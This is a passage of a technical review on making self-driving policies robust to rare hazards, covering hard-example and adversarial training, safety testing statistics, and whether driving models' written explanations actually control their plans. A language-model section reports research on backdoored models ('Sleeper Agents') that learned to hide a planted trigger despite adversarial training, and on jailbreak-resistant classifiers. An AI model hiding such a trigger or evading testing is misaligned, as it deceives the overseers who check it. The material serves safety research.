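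A Waymo study found that training on only the hardest driving segments can make a policy worse at ordinary driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to rank ten-second segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. They trained behavior-cloning policies on different selections of these segments and counted a simulated run as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The policy trained on all the segments failed in 9.7 percent of the hardest 1 percent of test scenes and in 4.4 percent of all test scenes. Training on only the hardest 10 percent of segments lowered these rates to 5.8 and 3.6 percent. Training on only the hardest 1 percent lowered the first rate to 7.7 percent but raised the second to 6.9 percent. That selection had 40,000 segments, compared with 6.4 million in the full set, so lack of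 data may explain some of the increase.

### Training on the worst errors

Developers can also let the policy's current errors determine which examples count. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes:

CVaR(*L*) = E[*L* | *L* > *ν*]

Here *L* is the loss on an example and *ν* is a cutoff, such as the loss that only the worst 10 percent of examples exceed. For each batch, the software calculates every loss, finds the cutoff and updates the network using only the examples whose loss is above it.

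A policy might have a loss of 0.1 on each of nine scenes and a loss of 5 on a tenth scene. Suppose a change to the network raises the loss on the nine scenes to 0.3 and lowers the loss on the other to 4. The average loss rises from 0.59 to 0.67, so ordinary training would work against the change, but CVaR over the worst tenth of scenes improves from 5 to 4.

*Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) tested CVaR training in a racing simulator with cars parked on the track. Most of the training data showed straight, empty road. One extra round of training with CVaR made the policy slightly worse on easy examples and better on hard ones, and collisions fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero. The test covered about 480 miles. If both policies drove that far, the original had about four collisions and the CVaR policy had none. If the two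 policies were equally safe, all four collisions would happen to the original one time in 16.

CVaR emphasizes the examples that the policy predicts worst, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. For example, a driver who changes lanes for no visible reason also produces a large loss. Neither CVaR nor oversampling can teach a policy to handle floods if the log contains none.

### Adding a reward to imitation

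Reinforcement learning can show a policy what happens after a bad action, which good demonstrations seldom do. The method that Lu and colleagues proposed, BC-SAC, adds behavior cloning to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, it maximizes

E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] + *λ* E[log *π*(*a*|*s*)]

The first term is the total reward in simulation, where *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less. The second is the log-probability that the policy gives to the human driver's actions, and *λ* sets its weight. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a meter from other road users and from the edge of the road, and falls as the car gets closer. A gap of 0.4 meters, for example, gives −0.6. The policy has to learn everything else, such as stopping at red lights, by imitation. In states that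 no human driver reached, it can learn only from the reward.

The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drove in the simulator during training and learned to match human driving there.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
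| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The widely quoted 38 percent reduction is a drop in failure rate from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, or from roughly 51 failures to 31 in an average run of about 1,200 test scenes. BC-SAC did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation across all scenes. It also covered less distance, so some of its safety probably came from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

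The simulator also affected the result because other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, whereas real drivers might have braked. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 happened because the car had departed from the recorded path and another vehicle ran into it, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

A reward can also help when the demonstrator sees more than the policy does, as with the dark patches that only the human driver could identify. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested this by restricting what a simulated driving policy could observe. Adding a small amount of reinforcement learning to behavior cloning made the policy safer.

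The BC-SAC result comes from an earlier generation of driving policies and covers difficult scenes rather than new ones. The training and test segments came from the same San Francisco fleet, so the test doesn't show how the policy would handle a kind of hazard missing from the data.

### Keeping only the critical moments

Reinforcement learning also suffers from the curse of rarity, because a simulated car spends most of its time in no danger. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues delete the uneventful steps and join the critical ones, so that the reward at the end of a run passes directly from one critical moment to the next.

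In one experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and earned 20 points whenever the car crashed. The training method discarded 99.3 percent of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes, whereas an otherwise identical network that trained on every step made no progress. The experiment trained only the traffic, though, not the car.

A later project applied the idea to driving itself, training a vehicle on near misses as well as crashes. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the vehicle's safety performance at a test track improved by 90 percent after this training. Near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and they include an action that worked. Liu and Feng had argued that training needs both, because crashes alone provide penalties but no rewards. *Simulating the Unseen*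 (2025) makes a similar case for crash prediction and proposes generating near misses by slightly changing the circumstances of real events.

The announcement gives no crash counts, so it is hard to judge how certain the 90 percent figure is. Henry Liu, who directs the test facility, also describes a "seesaw problem," in which training fixes one failure and later another side of the same problem or a new one appears. A developer therefore has to retest the targeted hazard, old hazards, and ordinary driving after each round of training.

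### Traffic that adapts to the policy's weaknesses

If the dangerous scenes stay the same, a policy can learn to handle those scenes and little else. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains the driving policy and an attacker in turns. The attacker is a network that moves another vehicle:

1. For a recorded traffic scene, it proposes several paths that the other vehicle might take.
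2. Software estimates the reward that the driving policy would earn against each path, using the policy's recent drives.
3. Training makes the attacker more likely to propose the paths that lower this reward.
4. The driving policy trains against the new attacks, and the cycle repeats with updated estimates.

The ideal attacker would choose path *Y* with a probability proportional to

*P*(*Y*) exp(−*J*(*Y*)/*τ*)

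where *P* is the path's probability in normal traffic and *J* is the driving policy's reward. A path 99 times rarer than another becomes equally likely if it lowers the reward by an extra 4.6*τ*. When *τ* was close to zero, the attacker always picked the worst path, and the driving policy learned less than it did at a moderate value.

The researchers compared ADV-0 with training on recorded traffic, training on rule-based attacks, and an earlier adversarial method called CAT. Each crash rate in the table is an average over six reinforcement learning algorithms. None of the four policies trained against SAGE, another attack generator. The last column comes from real recordings that the researchers had set aside because they contained very close encounters, hard braking or unusual paths.

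| Traffic in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, SAGE attacks | Near misses, rare real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 33.9% | 89.5% |
| Fixed-rule attacks | 20.1% | 31.2% | 74.5% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 30.7% | 83.0% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 26.3% | 63.5% |

Excessive caution doesn't explain the improvement. In recorded traffic, the ADV-0 policies completed 74 percent of their routes on average, compared with 69 percent for policies trained without attacks. The ADV-0 policies still crashed in about one ordinary scene in six.

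The results on real events are encouraging because nobody designed those events to resemble ADV-0's attacks. However, a near miss here means a close pass without a collision, so the near-miss rate would also fall if some close passes became crashes. The smallest time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds, which makes that explanation less likely. The events also all involve the movements of road users. ADV-0 can train a policy on unfamiliar cut-ins, but its attacker can't create hazards such as a flooded road.

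ADV-0 also comes with a theorem that gives a minimum for the policy's expected reward in real traffic. The minimum is the reward against the attacker minus

[√2 *γV*/(1 − *γ*)] × √KL

where *V* is the largest possible long-run reward and KL measures how far the attacker departs from normal traffic. If *γ* is 0.99 and the KL divergence is only 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times *V*, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

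### Unsafe plans that nobody drove

Demonstrations show one acceptable plan for a scene but not which nearby plans would end in a crash. Sampling the policy repeatedly might reveal bad plans. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a driving policy that also predicts future camera images, but eight plans for the same scene differed by an average of only 2 centimeters.

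Their method, NegWAM, instead searches a library of 16,000 paths for those that pass within a meter of the human driver's path and score zero on an automatic safety check. During training, a plan that comes too close to one of these bad paths adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.9*a* − *d*)

Here *a* is the average distance between the bad path and the human path, and *d* is the average distance between the bad path and the policy's plan. If *a* is 0.8 meters, the penalty applies when the plan is within an average of 0.72 meters of the bad path. A plan that matches the human path exactly gets no penalty. A second part of the training teaches the network to judge whether a path suits the scene.

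NegWAM scored 40.4 on a set of hard driving scenes, about 4 percent above the best comparable method. On routine scenes it scored 93.3, compared with 92.9 for the strongest alternative, so it shows no sign of having become overcautious. The safety check that selected the bad paths also produces these scores, which could favor NegWAM. In a more independent closed-loop test in a different simulator, HUGSIM, it scored 30.6, compared with 27.2 for a similar policy.

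The one-meter limit can exclude the mistake a policy makes when it falls back on typical behavior. Suppose a driver traveling at 10 meters per second brakes at 3 meters per second squared, and the policy would have kept cruising. Over four seconds, the two paths are about 9.5 meters apart on average, so NegWAM would never select cruising as a bad example. The method is better suited to teaching a car not to clip an obstacle that it is already steering around.

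Other researchers simulate what would happen if a policy followed different plans. Lin, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They reconstructed recorded streets in 3D so that software could render what the cameras would have seen from a different path. They rotated, shortened and slightly scrambled a policy's plans, tested the altered plans in the reconstruction and kept those that earned the most reward. They then trained a second network to correct the original policy's plans and a third to predict each plan's long-term reward.

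With both networks, the driving policy UniAD completed 93.6 percent of its routes in familiar kinds of scene, up from 39.4 percent, and its no-collision score rose from 56.9 to 76.4. A diffusion policy trained on the new data alone scored 45.1 overall, below the corrected UniAD at 66.4 and LTF, another policy that had never used the data, at 46.7.

The reconstructions become unreliable far from the recorded path, so Lin and colleagues discarded any drive that strayed too far. Their method therefore covers mistakes near familiar driving better than new hazards. They also had only ten safety-critical test scenes, so even a policy that passed all ten could have a true failure rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

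### Self-play and generated scenes

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars, so difficult encounters arise as the copies learn. For *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws vehicles, people and obstacles as plain boxes. These simple graphics let it simulate 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that had exact information about the scene. A student policy that had only images then drove every car and learned from the teacher through DAgger. Finally, they adapted the student's image processing to real cameras.

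They tested the result in HUGSIM against a planner of the same design that had learned from human driving. Higher scores are better:

| Difficulty | Trained on human driving | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play had the better average score without copying human paths, but the gain came almost entirely from medium scenes. In extreme scenes, it scored about a third lower and completed 35 percent of the route, versus 47 percent. Self-play produces unusual traffic, but other events, such as a road collapsing, can happen only if someone programs them into the simulator. Gigapixel does include parked boxes that can block a lane.

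Other researchers generate the rare scenes directly. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the moment of a collision and works backward in time to find physically possible vehicle movements that lead to it. *RCG* (2025) scores generated scenes by comparing them with real crashes, to make them more plausible. Plausibility matters because training on implausible scenes could teach a car to brake for threats that never occur.

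Learned simulators can match real crash statistics closely. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, simulated traffic at a roundabout had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 at the real one. The types and severity of the crashes also matched police reports. This supports using the simulator for collisions like those in the reports, but it is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for events the reports don't contain.

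A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, could in principle generate images of a flood that no car recorded. Zhang and colleagues point out that training in such environments still suffers from visual errors, high costs and differences from reality. The images also don't determine the right action, so someone has to decide how deep the water is and whether the car should stop, turn around or drive through, and the policy will learn any mistakes in those decisions.

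### Adversarial training of language models

Language models allow a more direct search for rare failures, because people or other models can write new inputs at will. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury by training a classifier to screen its output. With a strict threshold, the classifier reduced the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent.

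Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on what the contractors found. After this training, contractors took an average of 44 minutes to find another failure, up from 20. With a tool that suggested changes to the text, they took 26 minutes, up from 13. The classifier performed as well as before on ordinary stories. But contractors could still find failures, and the longer search times mainly show that the classifier had become more resistant to the kinds of attack they had already used.

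Training on the failures that testers find can also leave the cause in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Testers who didn't know the phrase found other inputs that caused the same misbehavior, and the researchers trained the model to behave well on those. The model then became better at telling the real phrase from other inputs, and still misbehaved when the phrase appeared. Because the researchers had planted this fault, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

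More recent work uses models to generate the attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, used language models to turn written rules about permitted and forbidden content into training examples in many styles and languages. An early version of the classifiers resisted thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and still blocked types of attack that the researchers had kept out of training. This is some evidence that the classifiers generalize to new ways of asking for the same forbidden material, but it doesn't show that they generalize to new kinds of harm.

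### Showing that a rare failure became rarer

Testing a driving policy for rare failures can require more driving than training it does. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Liu and Feng put the fatality rate for human drivers at roughly one per 100 million miles. A developer would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatality to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers on this measure, and would arguably have to start again whenever the software changes substantially.

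Showing that a new policy fails less often than the old one requires observing failures from both. If the old policy crashes 30 times and the new one 15 times over the same distance, the estimated reduction is 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 73 percent. With 4 crashes against 2, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would include both a large reduction and a large increase.

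Feng and colleagues used their trained traffic to reduce the number of tests. Their simulated car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary drives of 400 meters. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent takes about 30 crashes (at 90 percent confidence), or 190 million drives. In the more hostile traffic, the car crashed in 1 drive in 310, and importance weights corrected for the hostility:

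estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the drives that end in a crash

Each crash is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the drive's traffic in ordinary conditions and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 ordinary drives but once in 10 test drives, a crash that it causes counts as one thousandth of a crash. This method needed an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer than testing in ordinary traffic. About 9,400 would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, but the weights vary widely, so a few crashes can dominate the estimate.

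The weights can also make a system look safer than it is. When Feng and colleagues let the test traffic gather its own training data as it learned, the traffic caused more and more crashes, yet the weighted estimate of the ordinary crash rate came out too low. The estimate was too low because the traffic concentrated on some kinds of crash and seldom produced others. They corrected this by gathering the data with a fixed traffic policy, then checked the estimates against 234 million ordinary simulated drives. No such check exists for a hazard missing from the simulator, because its probability is zero in both test and ordinary traffic.

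Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict language model failures too rare to appear in a normal test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they estimated how likely each prompt in a small sample was to produce a harmful answer, then used the most dangerous prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompts in a much larger sample would be. The forecasts held up for samples up to about a thousand times larger. They apply only if users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, so they don't cover determined attackers, who will send different kinds.

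A developer can test whether training generalizes to new kinds of event by leaving one kind out of training and testing the policy on it. For example, a driving policy could be trained on fallen trees, debris and stopped trucks, then tested on simulated floods. The test should also include the same roads with harmless puddles, to detect a policy that has only learned to stop more often.

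## Reasoning and trajectory guidance at decision time

Training on rare events helps least with a hazard that nobody thought to include. A policy might still respond safely if it can reason about the hazard when it appears, or if other software can correct its plan before the car follows it.

### The case for reasoning

Suppose a self-driving car comes to a fallen power line lying across its lane. No driver in its training data met one, so the policy has no demonstration to copy. But a model pretrained on text has probably learned that a fallen line can be live, and its driving data contain thousands of stops made for other reasons. If it writes "a power line is down across the lane, so stop", the policy only has to carry out a familiar maneuver.

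This works only if driving training leaves the general knowledge intact. Chembu and colleagues also used their benchmark to compare driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for the model it was built on. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 points below the model it was built on. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so part of Alpamayo's drop may come from failing to follow the answer format rather than from lost knowledge.

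### A written cause, then a trajectory

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA, describes the predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5. The model plans in two stages:

1. A vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why.
2. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into accelerations and turns for the next 6.4 seconds. It can draw on the explanation, but also directly on the images and the recent motion.

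NVIDIA calls the explanation a chain of causation. Each chain in the training data contains a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and includes only the causes of that decision. Labelers had to find the causes in the two seconds of video before the decision, so that they could not cite something the driver had not yet seen. The full dataset has 700,000 video segments, and AI models wrote most of the labels.

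On hard driving scenes, the closest of six plans was on average 0.994 meters from the recorded path when the model output only trajectories. Writing explanations first reduced that distance to 0.868 meters, the widely quoted 12 percent improvement. A third version wrote only brief maneuver labels, such as "gentle decelerate", without stating causes, and its average distance was 0.928 meters, which is about half the improvement that full explanations gave.

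The closed-loop evidence is thinner. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the share with a close encounter fell from 4 percent (±3 percentage points) to 3 percent (±2), a 25 percent reduction but a difference of about one scenario. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 percent. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a company overview from August 2026, instead gives a 35 percent reduction in close encounters. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports this as a fall from 17 to 11 percent, but the original paper gave those figures for leaving the road. Even if the later account is right, close encounters fell from roughly 13 scenarios to 8.

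NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the explanations, with another AI model grading them from 0 to 5. When the grade was the only reward, it rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the share of plans that matched their explanations fell from 62 to 53 percent. Adding a reward for matching raised the share to 85 percent and made the plans more accurate.

### Does the explanation control the plan?

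*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy decides. Alpamayo-R1's gains are evidence only of functional reasoning. For example, training on explanations might teach a network to notice traffic cones, which would improve its driving even if the reasoning text had no effect on its plans.

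In the earlier test in which Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations that called for a stop rose to 99 percent, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 meters. The increase may partly reflect the extra room ahead, since a sideways car takes up less of the lane's length. The stopped car was also just 8 meters away, and most plans already braked nearly to a halt at that distance, so there was little room for the explanations to change them. Turning the car changed the images as well as the explanations, and the researchers treat the result as supporting evidence rather than proof.

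Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided the second problem by editing the text and leaving the images alone. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right", for instance, and let the model plan from the edited explanation. Because any change of wording can disturb a plan a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

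effect = distance(edited plan, original plan) − distance(paraphrased plan, original plan)

They also blanked the cameras to compare each model's response to text with its response to losing camera input. The last column of the table shows how often an unedited plan ended on the side (left or right) stated in its explanation.

| Model | Cameras blanked | Explanation deleted | Decision rewritten | Plan ended on the stated side |
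|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 3.24 m | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 3.28 m | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 71 of 155 |
| AutoVLA | 2.58 m | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 66 of 74 |

Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its plans about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, so the text has some influence. But the direction stated in the text predicted where the car would end up no better than chance. The second measure is crude, because the road may curve, and a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later.

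AutoVLA shows the opposite pattern. Its plans nearly always matched its text, and on a second dataset they matched in 187 of 202 cases. But deleting its explanation changed the plan more than rewriting the decision did. The text and the plan may agree because both follow from the same inputs, including a driving instruction such as "turn left". A developer who checks only for agreement would rate AutoVLA's reasoning highly but learn little about whether correcting the text would fix the car's driving.

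Manalu and colleagues also erased the object an explanation had cited and reran the models. The object no longer appeared in the new explanations, so the text does depend on the scene. Some of the new plans still did not carry out the maneuver the new text described.

Only some parts of the reasoning text also affect the actions of robot arms. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting object names in a robot policy's reasoning affected its actions, but corrupting spatial terms or the order of steps did not. The paper's own system, TRUST, predicts from a partly written explanation whether the finished one will be correct, and steers the writing before the robot acts. This can help only to the extent that the robot's actions depend on the text.

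None of these tests covers Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026. It is more than three times the size of Alpamayo-1.5 and scores somewhat higher in closed-loop simulation (1.50 against 1.37), but that score doesn't measure whether its explanations have more control over its driving.

### When reasoning only makes a model more cautious

Even reasoning that changes a decision may not improve it. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) studied counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened if some cause had been absent. They trained two versions of each of several small vision-language models on accident videos. One version wrote a sentence of the form "without that car cutting in, there would have been no accident" before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going, and the other chose without writing this sentence.

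The reasoning made most of the models more cautious but no better at telling accidents from ordinary driving. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognized 75.6 percent of accidents, up from 60.9 percent, but its accuracy on videos without an accident fell from 49.4 to 32.6 percent. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured on the *d*′ scale used earlier for agents, hardly changed (0.26 without the reasoning, 0.24 with it), so it had mainly become more likely to say "accident". In ordinary driving videos, it chose to stop or slow down 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent without the reasoning. Reinforcement learning left a gap of similar size.

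Oh and Lee then hid parts of the videos. People changed their decisions mostly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. Qwen with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52 percent of cases when the cause was hidden, 55 percent when an irrelevant object was, and 52 percent when a patch of background was. Reasoning can therefore shift a policy's default from cruising toward stopping without improving its response to the hazard.

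On a set of ordinary drives, Oh and Lee compared driving models trained with and without counterfactual data. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a meter sideways, the model trained with counterfactual data planned a comparable move 5.6 percent of the time, versus 18.9 percent for the model trained without it. A model that rarely plans such moves can still have a low average error because most of the recorded driving was straight. These were open models of modest size, and larger ones may use counterfactuals better.

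### Steering the plan while the network generates it

If the explanation has too little control over the plan, software can act on the plan directly. Cercola and colleagues did this to show that Alpamayo-1.5 was able to brake. They left the network's weights unchanged and added a penalty for going too far forward, which they call an energy. At each step of turning noise into a plan, the update is

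*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + Δ*t* *v*(*x*ₖ, *t*ₖ; *c*) − *η*ₖ∇*E*(*x*ₖ; *s*)

Here *x*ₖ is the unfinished plan after *k* steps, and *v* is the direction in which the network would move it, given its usual inputs *c*. Without the last term, this is the ordinary procedure. *E* is the penalty, *s* is the information about the obstacle, and ∇*E* is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it pushes the plan toward safety. The strength of this push, *η*ₖ, is greatest in the middle steps and small at the start and end.

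The guidance works as follows:

1. Take the distance to the obstacle's center, then subtract half the obstacle's length, the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and a safety margin. The result is how far the car may travel.
2. At each step, measure how far the unfinished plan goes beyond that limit. The main part of the penalty grows with roughly the square of the excess.
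3. Apply the update, which combines the network's own step with a push back toward the limit.

Suppose the obstacle's center is 20 meters ahead and the three distances to subtract are 2, 4 and 2 meters. The car may travel at most 12 meters. A point in the plan at 15 meters is 3 meters too far and adds a penalty of about 9. One at 18 meters adds about 36 and gets twice as strong a push, while a point at 10 meters adds almost nothing. Smaller terms discourage reversing and jerky motion. The extra calculation takes 3.8 milliseconds in a planning cycle of 2.3 seconds.

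Given exact obstacle positions, this guidance cut bad plans from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, as reported earlier. In the closed-loop test with vehicles that stopped ahead, collisions fell from 13 of 24 runs to none. But the car typically stayed 18 meters clear of the stopped vehicle, and the guidance was on throughout. These runs show that guidance can make the car stop, but not that it leaves the car's driving unchanged when no stop is necessary. In the 273 ordinary scenes that required no braking, guided plans still became shorter as the object got closer.

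### Replacing the exact positions

A real car has no simulator to supply obstacle positions. Cercola and colleagues therefore trained small decoders to estimate from Alpamayo's own visual signals whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. The table shows the results at six simulated sites that the decoders had not seen:

| Source of the obstacle's position | Plans entering its space |
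|---|---|
| No guidance | 65.0% |
| Pooled visual signals, wide camera | 28.6% |
| Pooled visual signals, wide and telephoto cameras | 18.5% |
| Decoder that keeps track of image position, wide camera | 11.7% |
| Exact position | 6.0% |

Pooling the signals across the whole image discards much of the information about where the obstacle is. The resulting estimates put nearby obstacles too far away, so the guidance acted too late or not at all. The best decoder did not shorten plans on empty roads and so caused no needless stops, but the new sites had only 12 such scenes, so the true rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

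The decoders, which were trained on CARLA's computer graphics, failed when the images changed more. They could not tell hazards from harmless scenes in reconstructions of real streets. Retraining them on the reconstructions restored much of their ability to detect vehicles and judge distance. They still had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead at normal speed, a distinction a car needs to avoid braking hard in ordinary traffic.

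The written explanation can help decide when to switch the guidance on, even though it has little effect on the plan. In one test, a visual detector caught 71 percent of the cases that needed guidance. Also flagging every case where the explanation called for caution raised this to 87 percent, but false alarms rose from 11 to 18 percent. With a better visual detector, using the explanation raised the share of cases caught by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 points.

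This penalty also covers only one kind of hazard, a stationary object in the lane, and only one response to it. Handling a flooded road or an officer's hand signal would require designing a different penalty and a way to detect when it applies.

### Rejecting plans after the network has finished

A simpler approach lets the policy finish several plans and discards the unsafe ones. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) applies this to DiffusionDrive. It takes the policy's preferred plan and makes copies with the heading or speed changed by 5 percent, or the path moved sideways by less than a meter. It adds the policy's second and third choices, scores every candidate against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest. Training also penalizes leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving abruptly.

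On 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the number of plans that scored zero fell from 653 to 340. A plan scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or goes the wrong way. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer plans leaving the road, down from 448 to 154. Other failures, including collisions, fell only from 205 to 186. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of training and selection, so how much each contributed is unknown.

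Selection can't find a safe plan if the policy never produced one. Plans from one policy tend to resemble each other, so six plans can all be bad more often than the roughly 4 percent of the time expected if they were independent and 58.1 percent of plans were bad. Cercola and colleagues report that all six of Alpamayo's plans entered the object's space in 21.5 percent of real scenes, and that guidance resolved 91 percent of those scenes. The 21.5 percent is hard to reconcile with the 2.5 percent of plans they report elsewhere for their real scenes, so the exact figure should be treated with caution.

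The small changes in DriveSafer suit a car about to clip a curb better than one that has fallen back on cruising. At 10 meters per second, a plan covers 40 meters in four seconds, and slowing by 5 percent shortens that to 38 meters. The second or third candidate plan may be a stop, and in one published example the system stopped for pedestrians. If every candidate is unsafe, the car needs a separate fallback planner, whereas guidance can turn a cruising plan into a stop.

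Selection works with any policy that outputs a path, and its safety check can be a simple yes-or-no rule. Guidance needs a penalty that changes smoothly, as well as access to the steps by which the network builds its plan. Both still need information about where the danger is. A ladder in the road appears neither on DriveSafer's map nor among the predicted road users, so a plan to drive over it can get a perfect safety score.
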